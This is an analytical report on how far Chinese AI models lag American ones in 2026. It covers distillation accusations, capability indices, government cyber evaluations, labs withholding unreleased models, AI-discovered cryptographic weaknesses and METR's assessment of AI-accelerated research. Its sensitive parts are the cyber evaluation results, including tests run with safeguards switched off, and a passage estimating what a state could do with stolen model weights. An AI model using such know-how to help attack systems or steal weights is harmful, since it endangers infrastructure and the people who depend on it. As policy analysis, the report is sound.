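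The dispute sharpened in July 2026, after Moonshot released Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, accused the company of distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale, as Chow (2026) reported in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*. He also alleged that Moonshot had built an internal platform for distilling American models. Randy Xia, a member of Moonshot's team, replied sarcastically that the company must have set a world record by distilling, training and releasing a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July. The Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn carried his reply in *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*.

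Xia's dates are questionable, since scaling01 puts Fable's launch 37 days before K3's, which would be about 9 June. Five weeks is still very short for training a model of K3's size from scratch, so Fable probably isn't the source of most of its capability. But Moonshot could have trained K3 on Fable's answers in the last stage, or on earlier Claude models' answers before then. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that other researchers objected that the US government had shown no evidence, and that some pointed to K3's own technical innovations.

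The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* cites joint tests by British and American government institutes as indirect support for the accusation. K3 does well on general tests, but on a test of turning browser flaws into working attacks, it scored 32% and the leading American models scored 76%. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain few examples of such work. This is suggestive, but according to scaling01, K3 also did poorly on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and Anthropic has no similar reason to block mathematics. K3 may just be weaker on the hardest tasks of any kind.

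scaling01 thinks distillation explains some of China's recent gains, but doesn't know how much. On one popular index, Chinese models have improved faster than American ones since about August to October 2025, which might reflect distillation on a larger scale. It might equally reflect tuning for well-known tests, or the fact that following is easier than leading.

### How long a secret could last

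The matching times of 5 to 8 months are measured from a model's release, when rivals learn that an idea works and get a model they can question and distil. If a developer used a method only in a hidden model, rivals would have neither the evidence nor the model. OpenAI, for example, kept GPT-4 unreleased for about seven months after it finished training. A secret method could plausibly stay exclusive for a year if nobody leaked it or found it independently, though the history of reasoning models suggests that rivals are often working on the same ideas.

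The advantage from steady progress would be modest. If methods improve threefold a year, a developer whose methods are six months ahead needs 1.7 times less compute than its rival. At tenfold a year it needs 3.2 times less, and at fiftyfold, the top of Anson Ho's interval, 7 times less. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute could make up the difference through methods alone only with a year's exclusive lead at the tenfold rate or a single discovery with as large an effect as reasoning. A smaller advantage in methods would be enough if the follower also concentrated its chips, as in the earlier reallocation example.

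Six months is long enough to train a model for three months and use it for a few more. That could matter a great deal for a cyber operation, or for finding the next improvement before rivals have copied the last one. A follower that took the lead would have more trouble keeping it, because its opponent has more chips.

Outsiders might notice the change sooner from test scores. In simulations by Ho, Denain and colleagues, a doubling in the pace of progress usually became detectable within two to three months. But their method also detected an acceleration in 38% of the simulations that had none, and it needs scores from models that outsiders can test.

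## Capability tests: how far apart released models are

Once a developer releases a model, outsiders can judge it directly by giving it tasks and counting how many it solves. But governments want to know the lead in months. To convert test scores into months, an analyst needs to put models tested in different years on the same scale, then find when the leader reached the follower's present level.

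### Putting models on one scale

Raw scores are hard to compare over time. According to Epoch AI, the best models tend to get close to full marks on a test within one to three years, and testers then need a harder one. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams taken by people, deals with this by estimating the models' ability and the tasks' difficulty together.

CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses the simplest version:

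probability that model i solves task j = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

Here θᵢ is the model's ability and δⱼ is the task's difficulty. A model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability, and a better chance on easier tasks. A program searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. If an old model and a new one took different tests, CAISI can still compare them through other models that took both.

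On CAISI's scale, a 400-point increase multiplies a model's odds of solving a task (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by ten. In spring 2026, CAISI gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a score of 1,260 and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro a score of 800. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as high, so it should solve 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek has a 50% chance of solving.

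The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) works similarly but treats each test as a whole. It also estimates each test's slope, which is how sharply scores rise with ability.

### From points to months

The length of a lead in months depends on how fast the leader has been improving. The top ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models of September 2024, according to Epoch AI. Models without reasoning gained 6 points a year. A gap of 8 points equals a lead of about 7 months at the faster pace and 16 months at the slower one.

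Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models lagged American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to December 2025. For each day in that period, it took the best Chinese model available and found the last date on which the best American model was no better, treating scores within one point of each other as equal. This method does not assume a pace of progress. The lag ranged from 4 to 14 months and was longest in May 2024, just before a Chinese model first beat GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

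Much of that range comes from when models are released. The lag grows by a day for each day without a better Chinese model, then drops as soon as one comes out. So a sudden fall of several months can be normal, and isn't evidence that China has drawn on a hidden reserve.

The measured lag also depends on the rule for deciding when one model has caught up with another. Epoch AI compared open-weight models with closed ones between January and May 2026. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese. The average lag was four months if an open model counted as caught up once the closed model's lead was within statistical error, and six months if the open model had to score higher. Both lags correspond to the same gap of 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11.

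### DeepSeek V4 Pro: eight months or two

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and published the results on 1 May. The model performed about as well as GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier. On the tests that DeepSeek chose for its technical report, V4 Pro looked comparable to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

Some of CAISI's scores show where the difference comes from:

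| Test (percentage solved) | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| Fixing bugs in real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71 | 46 | 32 |

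DeepSeek's report left out the last three tests. CAISI built PortBench itself and doesn't publish it, and only a limited number of outsiders may have seen the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. A developer can't easily train for such tests, on purpose or by accidentally including the answers in its training data. CAISI also committed to its set of tests in advance, so it couldn't pick the ones DeepSeek did badly on.

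Eight months is therefore the better estimate of the overall lag, but it depends on the choice of subjects. CAISI gave equal weight to five subjects, and the only abstract reasoning test in its results was ARC-AGI-2, on which DeepSeek did poorly. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this newer Chinese model, released in June, was similar to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, a lag of six months. The results for GLM-5.2 included no abstract reasoning test, which may explain some of the apparent improvement from eight months to six.

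### Kimi K3: one model, several lags

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and estimates of how far it lagged behind American models soon varied widely. The headline of Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the gap at a couple of weeks, and the article quoted Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who wrote that China had caught up. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) noted that American policymakers had been taking comfort in estimates of six to 12 months.

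scaling01 worked out the lag on two indices. The first, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, combines several tests into a score between 0 and 100. On it, K3 fell between two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, which had come out 49 and 37 days earlier. The lag was therefore 1.2 to 1.6 months.

For the second index, the ECI, scaling01 calculated a preliminary score of 155.5 from the results then available. That put K3 between GPT-5.3-Codex, released in early February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released in early March, and gave a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. Fitting trend lines through each country's best models gave a longer lag on both indices:

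| Kimi K3's lag, as calculated by scaling01 | Nearest American models | Trend lines |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 1.2–1.6 months | 2.9 months |
| Estimated ECI | 4.4–5.3 months | 6.1 months |

The indices differ even on whether China is catching up. If the trends continue, Chinese models will pass American ones on the Artificial Analysis index in late 2027, but not on the ECI.

scaling01 trusts the ECI more. Tasks for AI agents and short programming problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and the index doesn't adjust for how hard each test is. scaling01 regards it as a measure of everyday usefulness. For an official worried about a rival's most dangerous capabilities, the ECI is closer to what matters, though it too reduces very different skills to one number.

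The ECI estimate of 4.4 to 5.3 months is also too precise, because that range reflects only the gap between two release dates. K3's score has a 90% interval of 153.9 to 158.2. On Epoch AI's list from that spring, the bottom of the interval is close to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and the top to GPT-5.5, released in late April. The lag could plausibly be anywhere from three to seven months.

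Projected leads are longer. scaling01 estimated that Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April, would score 161 on the ECI, and projected when Chinese models would reach that score. Moonshot's own trend gives late December 2026, 8.6 months after the announcement. The trend for all leading Chinese models gives March 2027, or 11 months, with a 90% interval of 8.7 to 14.4 months. When K3 came out in mid-July, more than three of those months had passed, which left five to eight months on the two central projections.

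None of this shows that K3 was a sudden jump. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi notes that its preliminary ECI score lies exactly on the trend line for Chinese models. He thinks that once K3's unusually good test results are discounted, its practical performance may be about what one would expect for its size (2.8 trillion parameters).

### Large differences between skills

K3's capabilities are too uneven to describe with a single lag. It seems level with the frontier in web design but far behind in research mathematics. The Decoder reports that people who compared web pages built by different models preferred K3's to those of every American model. On the hardest section of FrontierMath, K3 solved about 39% of the problems, while some American models solved close to 90%.

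Kimi K3's cyber results are particularly uneven. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI ran the browser test mentioned earlier, which uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome that runs web programs. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any command on the target. The strongest models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. K3's 32% score came entirely from partial steps, such as making the program crash, which do not by themselves let an attacker take over a computer.

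K3 did better in an attack on a simulated company network. It reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best models. The simulated network had no defenders, so the test shows only that K3 can sometimes break into small, poorly protected systems by itself once it has initial access.

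These tests were preliminary. Because of how Moonshot hosted K3, the institutes could run only some of their cyber tests, and their overall cyber score for K3 is based only on the Chrome flaws. They also switched off the American models' outer safeguards, which would otherwise have blocked some of the work. That makes sense for comparing what the two countries could do, but an ordinary customer of the American companies would get less help than the institutes did.

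AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* also measures the cyber lag in months, using 70 short tasks and simulated networks. On the short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier, and on the networks it matched one released nearly seven months earlier. In 2025 the lag was 6 to 10 months. However, the American models that GLM-5.2 matched came out before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which made some of the largest gains in cyber capability that AISI has seen. AISI cautions that its result doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will repeat those gains.

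### How 2.7% and several months can both be true

Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 put the best American model, Claude Opus 4.6, only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed 2.0, in March (Rogelberg, 2026, *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI*). The gap was 39 points on Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one.

Arena scores resemble chess ratings, in which only differences between scores are meaningful. A 39-point difference means people would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. The gap is also 2.7% of the score, but that percentage depends on where the scale starts. If Arena added 1,000 points to every score, it would fall to 1.6% without any change in the models.

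A gap of a few per cent on the ECI can also amount to months of progress. At 14 points a year, a score of 155 rises by only about 9% in a year. A 2.7% gap at that level would be about 4 points, or between three and four months of progress. Arena and the ECI measure different things, so this isn't a conversion of Stanford's figure.

Easy tests also make gaps look small. On the science test and the three mathematics contests that CAISI used, GPT-5.5 averaged 98% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 95%. On the abstract puzzles, program rewriting and hacking puzzles, they averaged 76% and 41%. An analyst could calculate a gap of 3 or 35 percentage points, depending on which of these tests they used. Users may also notice little difference between two models in ordinary conversation, even if only one of them can do a hard piece of research.

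The same caution applies to estimates from Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that its estimates of the gap averaged 10 to 15% over the previous year, then fell to 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports that the gap was about 3% by October, following DeepSeek's release of V4.1 Flash. The fall is evidence that Chinese models were catching up on these tests, but it doesn't mean that the lead in months shrank by two thirds between May and October. China Daily also quotes Zhang Yaqin, a dean at Tsinghua University, who put the lag at two to three months.

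### Estimates from late 2026

By late November the outlook for China had worsened. Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind because of export controls, immature domestic chip systems and a crackdown on distillation. This is a forecast, so it doesn't contradict the shorter lags that others measured in the summer.

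Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases. It expects that gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all access to computing abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot has a reason to emphasise the harm that American restrictions might do. If each new model matches what the leader had five months earlier, a developer with a six-month gap between releases sees its lag grow from 5 months to 11 before the next release, with an average of 8. With a 12-month gap, the lag grows from 5 months to 17 and averages 11. China's overall lag would grow less, because other Chinese developers would release models in between.

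An average would then be an even less useful guide to the near future. A government that measured the lag just before a release would think it had much more time than if it had measured it a day later.

### Which tests to trust

Developers choose tests that suit their models. Moonshot published results on 35 tests, and K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's best released model at the time, on 19 of them. scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 involved images or agents and none covered cyber attacks, biology or very long documents. Even on this selection, K3 beat Fable 5 on only 12 tests, and Moonshot conceded that K3 trailed both American models overall. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, suspects that Moonshot tuned K3 for well-known tests at the expense of its general ability. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which competes with Moonshot, but Epoch AI reports evidence that open-weight models tend to do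 worse on private tests than on public ones.

Outsiders can't check whether the tasks in private tests are fair or the scoring is correct. CAISI also belongs to one of the two governments in the rivalry. It partly guards against bias by committing to a set of tests in advance and by reproducing some of the developers' published results to make sure it has set up the models properly.

American models don't always have a large lead on private tests. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a fully private test of office work, on which Fable 5 scored 1,574, K3 scored 1,543 and every other model scored lower. If the scale works like Arena's, Fable 5 would do better than K3 only about 54% of the time. So tuning for public tests can't explain all of K3's good results. The large gaps are on some kinds of hard task, including mathematics and attacks on software.

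Testers may also fail to draw out everything a model can do, a problem known as weak elicitation. In CAISI's mathematics tests, GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower without the instructions its developer recommended. AISI says it made no special effort to get the most out of open-weight models and has probably underestimated them slightly. A state that wanted to use such a model for an attack could train it further, write better software around it, and let it work for longer than the testers did. Weak elicitation of Chinese models makes the American lead look longer than it is.

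Other errors make the lead look shorter than it is. scaling01 thinks even the ECI understates it, because the index ignores how much computing a model needs to reach its score. K3 took nearly an hour per task on the office test and cost more to run than Claude Opus 4.8. American developers also test their models more thoroughly for safety before release, which scaling01 thinks could add another month to the true lead. Some errors overstate the lead and others understate it, but nobody has measured most of them, so there is no good reason to assume they cancel out.

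### What tests of released models can't show

Test scores leave out any better model that a developer hasn't released. They also don't measure how many copies of a model a country could run, which may matter as much as the model's quality in a large cyber operation.

Capability tests also can't show how a country reached its present level. In *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese capabilities into those that come from China's own chips, researchers and data, and those that come from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and other routes. They want to know what would happen to the gap if American developers slowed down. Today's lag could be the same whether or not Chinese developers depend heavily on American models. If they do, their progress would slow too, and if they don't, they could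 catch up during the slowdown.

Testers also can't tell how much of a country's compute went into training a model. If one country used 10% of its compute and another used 50%, their models can have the same score, but only the first country could still greatly enlarge its next training run. In the earlier example, moving from 10% to 50% added about 10 ECI points, more than the 8 points that separated the best open-weight models from the best closed ones in early 2026.

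## Disclosures: what laboratories know before the public does

By the time a developer releases a model, its staff may have been using it for weeks and may already be training its successor. Outsiders learn about these release gaps mainly from developers' public statements and system cards (the technical documents that accompany new models).

### Why developers hold models back

Some of the delay is for testing. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a 24-hour review, done before staff could use the model widely, to check that the model wouldn't damage the company's own systems. Anthropic had never done this for an earlier model. Outside groups, including government organisations, later tested the model for dangers such as the ability to help with cyber attacks.

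Fear of misuse can delay a release much longer. Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers without human help, so Anthropic gave it only to a few partners for defensive work. OpenAI's Astra model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cyber capability. OpenAI planned a broad release but limited the strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The release gap for such a model could be close to zero in ordinary programming and large in hacking.

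Laboratories may also hold back models because of legal risk and cost. In July 2026 scaling01 suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic were withholding their best models because it was unclear how the law applied to frontier releases. Mythos was rumoured to have ten trillion parameters, more than three times as many as Kimi K3. A model that large is expensive to run, and chips that serve it to customers can't be used for research at the same time.

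A developer can also use a hidden model to build the next one, while rivals cannot query or distil it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* charts code written per engineer and marks the start of internal access to Mythos Preview separately from its release. By the second quarter of 2026, engineers were contributing eight times as many lines a day as before, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

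A company worried about misuse has a reason to announce what its model can do, as Anthropic did, but a company protecting a research advantage has a reason to keep quiet. Announcing a dangerous model also brings publicity, and *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compares Anthropic's launch to OpenAI's promotion of GPT-2 in 2019.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's staff had what the system card calls the "first early version" of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the announcement on 7 April. Nearly all the published test results come from the final snapshot. The six-week gap therefore applies to an unfinished version, and scaling01 considers the completion date unclear.

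Ordinary customers waited longer for a model of similar strength. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 around 9 June, fifteen weeks after staff began using the early Mythos Preview. scaling01 puts Fable 5 at 160 on the ECI, against 161 for Mythos Preview, and thinks Fable 5 is probably a smaller model distilled from Mythos Preview. But Anthropic (2026) describes Fable 5 as one of two configurations of a new model, the other being Mythos 5, which went only to trusted partners.

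Outsiders had little warning of Mythos Preview. Anthropic's most recent risk report at the time covered nothing stronger than Claude Opus 4.6. Yet Anthropic seemed to have made half a year's normal progress in two months, according to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. An analyst who judged the company by its public models in March could have missed most of that progress, even though the secrecy lasted only six weeks.

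Anthropic interviewed the people involved and credited the gains it could identify to human research. It didn't explain the advance because the details were "research-sensitive", according to passages quoted in *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*. In the first weeks, employees claimed the model had made major research contributions by itself, but the claims didn't hold up. If Anthropic is right about the cause, rivals saw the effect of a better method without learning what the method was.

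Other release gaps are less well documented. OpenAI released GPT-4 about seven months after it finished training. In mid-July 2026, scaling01 presumed that GPT-6 had finished training. On 1 September, OpenAI said it would soon release Astra, its GPT-6 model. If scaling01's guess was right, the gap is at least six weeks.

### Weaknesses in working cryptography

The US government learned of one hidden capability before the public did. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had independently discovered flaws in cryptographic methods that internet security depends on. Because these flaws are mathematical, they have been there from the start. The companies had promptly reported them to the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

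The public heard about the discoveries in stages. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer codes designed to withstand quantum computers. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported that, according to a joint statement by the NSA and two other federal bodies, AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, but there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Tangermann (2026), in *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*, noted that the NSA's own release that day used the words "significant threat".

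According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), even cybersecurity experts struggled to tell how serious the problem was. Rumours had already spread that AI was close to solving P versus NP, a mathematical problem with large implications for encryption. Two days before the NSA's warning, Anthropic had described a theoretical attack on post-quantum standards, but independent cryptographers considered the attack impractical. The companies later said that this work was unrelated to the weaknesses and that the post-quantum standards were unaffected. Meanwhile, Bitcoin fell sharply and shares in cybersecurity companies rose.

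The companies didn't name the algorithms, publish their methods or say exactly when they found the weaknesses. They said only that it was "in recent months", so the government may have known for a few weeks or much longer. The Financial Times reported that the findings don't break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. According to The Record, Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use.

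Anthropic had been much more open in July. Its paper *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks found with Mythos Preview, one on a proposed digital signature scheme and one on a reduced version of the widely used AES cipher. Neither affected a system in use. If companies generally publish harmless findings and withhold dangerous ones, the public record will understate how much their best models can help an attacker.

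The December case shows that a strategically important capability can appear without any visible change in chips or any released model to test, but not how large the advantage was. A mathematical weakness may still take years of computing to exploit, and outsiders can't judge how much computing is needed without knowing the algorithm and the attack.

Because two companies found weaknesses separately, a third might too. Anthropic and OpenAI hinted at this by noting that "American labs are not the only research labs". But both have far more compute than any Chinese developer. Outsiders also cannot tell how close together their discoveries were without knowing the dates.

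A government that hears about such weaknesses first can repair its own systems, read other countries' messages, or both. No public evidence shows that the US exploited these weaknesses, but a Chinese official couldn't rule it out. Washington gave up some of any such advantage by calling for faster upgrades, perhaps because it expected others to find the same flaws. Upgrades protect only future messages. The NSA warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to unlock later (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*).

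### How fast Anthropic is advancing

A rival might want to know how quickly a laboratory is improving even more than what its latest model can do. METR, the AI evaluator, had unusually good access to that information at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working there from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI.

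METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the ECI, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR got only 1.4 when it included other developers' models. It suggested that the difference might arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to the tests than others are.

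METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration, though AI alone couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training.

Readers can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". If so, the company believes its rivals could get more from their existing chips by copying what it knows, which would be an algorithmic overhang for them. But companies also keep secrets out of habit, and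 METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

METR took no payment from Anthropic but acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticised redactions. One member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic.

Hidden models affect estimates of AI progress. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the public models alone could be read as one jump at Mythos Preview, with no change in pace before or after. Adding recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. scaling01's July figures show a similar effect, with Anthropic gaining 25 ECI points a year if Mythos Preview is included and 18 if it isn't.

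Anthropic's account changed over the autumn. In August its public risk report described a significant speed-up from AI, though less than a doubling. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, with a higher figure described as plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

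The threshold is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thought Anthropic had already crossed it. In early November Anthropic said in its share prospectus only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended version on 10 November, it said it had done so, based on the overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

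That position is compatible with METR's central figures. If progress has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made it 1.8 times as fast, just short of the threshold. The uncertainty in these figures is far larger than that difference. Anthropic's expectations are even harder for outsiders to assess, because the company can base them on models still in training and on internal forecasts.

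### Chinese developers

There is much less evidence of release gaps at Chinese developers, and Stamos offered none for his remark about their private models. If scaling01 is right that they do lighter safety testing, their release gaps could be about a month shorter than American ones. Chinese developers also need customers and a reputation, which gives them reason to release good models quickly.

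A shortage of chips gives laboratories a reason to delay releases, since serving a model to the public takes compute away from research. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases, and for part of that time it probably has a better model in some stage of completion. This is normal development and doesn't imply a secret reserve.

Chinese developers had shown little sign of a general move away from open weights up to July 2026. DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 were all open-weight models. But a developer can publish one model's weights while keeping a stronger model private. If Chinese developers stopped publishing weights, outsiders could still test their models through paid services, but they would depend on the developers for access and couldn't run the models on their own machines.

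### A longer lead or a shorter one

The earlier example of a leader 12 points ahead shows how release gaps distort a stated lead. The follower gains 1.5 points a month, so it needs eight months to reach the leader's best public model. Suppose each side may also have an unreleased model 6 points better than its public one.

| Who has an unreleased model | True gap | Forward-looking lead |
|---|---|---|
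| Neither | 12 points | 8 months |
| Only the leader | 18 points | 12 months |
| Only the follower | 6 points | 4 months |
| Both | 12 points | 8 months |

A leader gaining 4 points a month would need six weeks to add those 6 points, but the follower would need four months to match them. A short release gap can therefore hide a much longer lead if the leader has sped up. Most of the documented gaps are American, which suggests that a hidden American advantage is more likely than a hidden Chinese one, but this evidence is weaker than it looks because American companies publish system cards that reveal such gaps.

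Developers can also do more with a model than their customers can. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, guesses that AI companies run their models with about 10,000 times as much compute as ordinary users do. So even after a release, outside tests may underestimate what the developer can achieve with the same model.

### Theft of model weights

A model's weights are its trained parameters, and anyone who has them and suitable hardware can run the model. A state that stole the weights of an unreleased model would gain that model's capability without the experiments and months of training that produced it. In the example, a follower 18 points behind would catch up as soon as it got the model working.

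Withholding a model prevents rivals from distilling it through customer accounts, but it also makes the weights more valuable to steal. According to scaling01, full distillation requires access to the model itself, so a thief could also distil it more effectively than a customer could.

The thief would still need many chips to use a very large model at scale. If Mythos does have ten trillion parameters and each takes one byte, the weights alone would fill the memory of about 100 of Nvidia's H20 chips, which hold 96 gigabytes each. China's 1.5 million H20s could then run at most about 14,000 copies, compared with almost 190,000 copies of a model that needs eight chips. But 14,000 copies would be plenty for cyber operations or research.

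Weights don't include the training data or the expertise needed to build a successor. If the leader kept gaining 4 points a month and the follower went back to 1.5, the gap would return to 15 points after six months. The gap would grow more slowly if the stolen model sped up the follower's research.

A government that stole a model would have good reason not to release it. Tests of public models would show the same lead as before, and even the victim might not know that the lead was gone. Anthropic lists controls against weight theft in the Mythos Preview system card, and in December both companies said they had tightened security around their most capable models. Neither gives enough detail for outsiders to judge whether the measures would stop a determined state.

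## Combined estimates: how uncertain a lead in effective compute is

A government that wants a single figure for its lead has to combine estimates of the rival's chips, the share of them used for frontier work, and the efficiency of the rival's methods. Each estimate is uncertain, and the errors multiply because effective compute is the product of all three. With plausible inputs, a lead estimated at about eight months could be anywhere from zero to 17 months.

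### From a ratio to months

Let R be the leader's effective compute divided by the rival's, and let g be the factor by which effective compute grows each year. Then

lead in months = 12 × log(R) ÷ log(g)

The leader's effective compute t months ago was its present level divided by g^(t/12). That equals the rival's present level when g^(t/12) = R, and solving for t gives the formula.

If R is 5 and g is 10, the lead is 12 × 0.70 ÷ 1, or 8.4 months. If R is 1, there is no lead, and if R is below 1, the result is negative, meaning the rival is ahead by that many months. The lead is backward-looking if g is the leader's past growth and forward-looking if g is the follower's future growth.

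### An illustrative calculation

R is itself the product of three ratios between the leader and the rival:

R = ratio of chips × ratio of shares given to frontier work × ratio of algorithmic efficiency

As an illustration, suppose the leader has 5 times the rival's chips, with a 90% interval of 3 to 8. Suppose also that the two countries seem to use the same share of their chips for frontier work and to have equally good methods. Assume that the ratio of their shares and the ratio of the quality of their methods could each be wrong by a factor of 3 in either direction.

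The range for chips is close to published counts. The United States had about 15 million H100e at the end of 2025, and ChinaTalk estimated that China could use 2.8 million, including rentals, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The ratio of US to Chinese compute is therefore 5.4, with a range of 3.1 to 8.3. Other counts favour the US more. Customs records in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* suggest that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the US and about 10% in China, a ratio of about 7. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) put Chinese companies' share of the world total at just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips.

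The share given to frontier work is harder to estimate. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* warns that its data track who owns chips, not who uses them. The estimate also depends heavily on how the share is defined. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), which models national AI power, multiplies a country's total compute by the fraction used for training, which it says was nearly 70% until recently. Final training runs seem to take only about 5% of OpenAI's compute. An analyst who used the broad definition for one country and the narrow one for the other would get R wrong by a factor of about 14.

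Good evidence suggests that efficiency varies too. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found substantial differences between developers in how much performance they get from a given amount of compute. It also found large differences between models from the same developer, so a developer's average efficiency isn't enough to predict how efficient its next model will be. If methods improve tenfold a year, a developer about six months ahead would gain a factor of 3 in efficiency.

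Multiplying all the worst cases together would give an R between 0.33 and 72, or a lead between minus 6 and plus 22 months. That range is too wide if the errors are independent, because they are unlikely all to be extreme in the same direction. A better calculation assumes that the errors are lognormal, meaning that an estimate is as likely to be 3 times too high as 3 times too low. The logarithms of the errors then follow a bell curve, and the half-widths of their intervals combine like this:

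√(0.21² + 0.48² + 0.48²) ≈ 0.71

The 0.21 comes from the chips, and each 0.48 comes from a factor of 3. R therefore has a central value of 5 and a 90% interval of about 1 to 25. If g is 10, the 90% interval for the lead has a half-width of 12 × 0.71, or about 8.5 months, and extends from 0 to 17 months. There is roughly a 5% chance that the supposed follower is already ahead.

### Current growth rates

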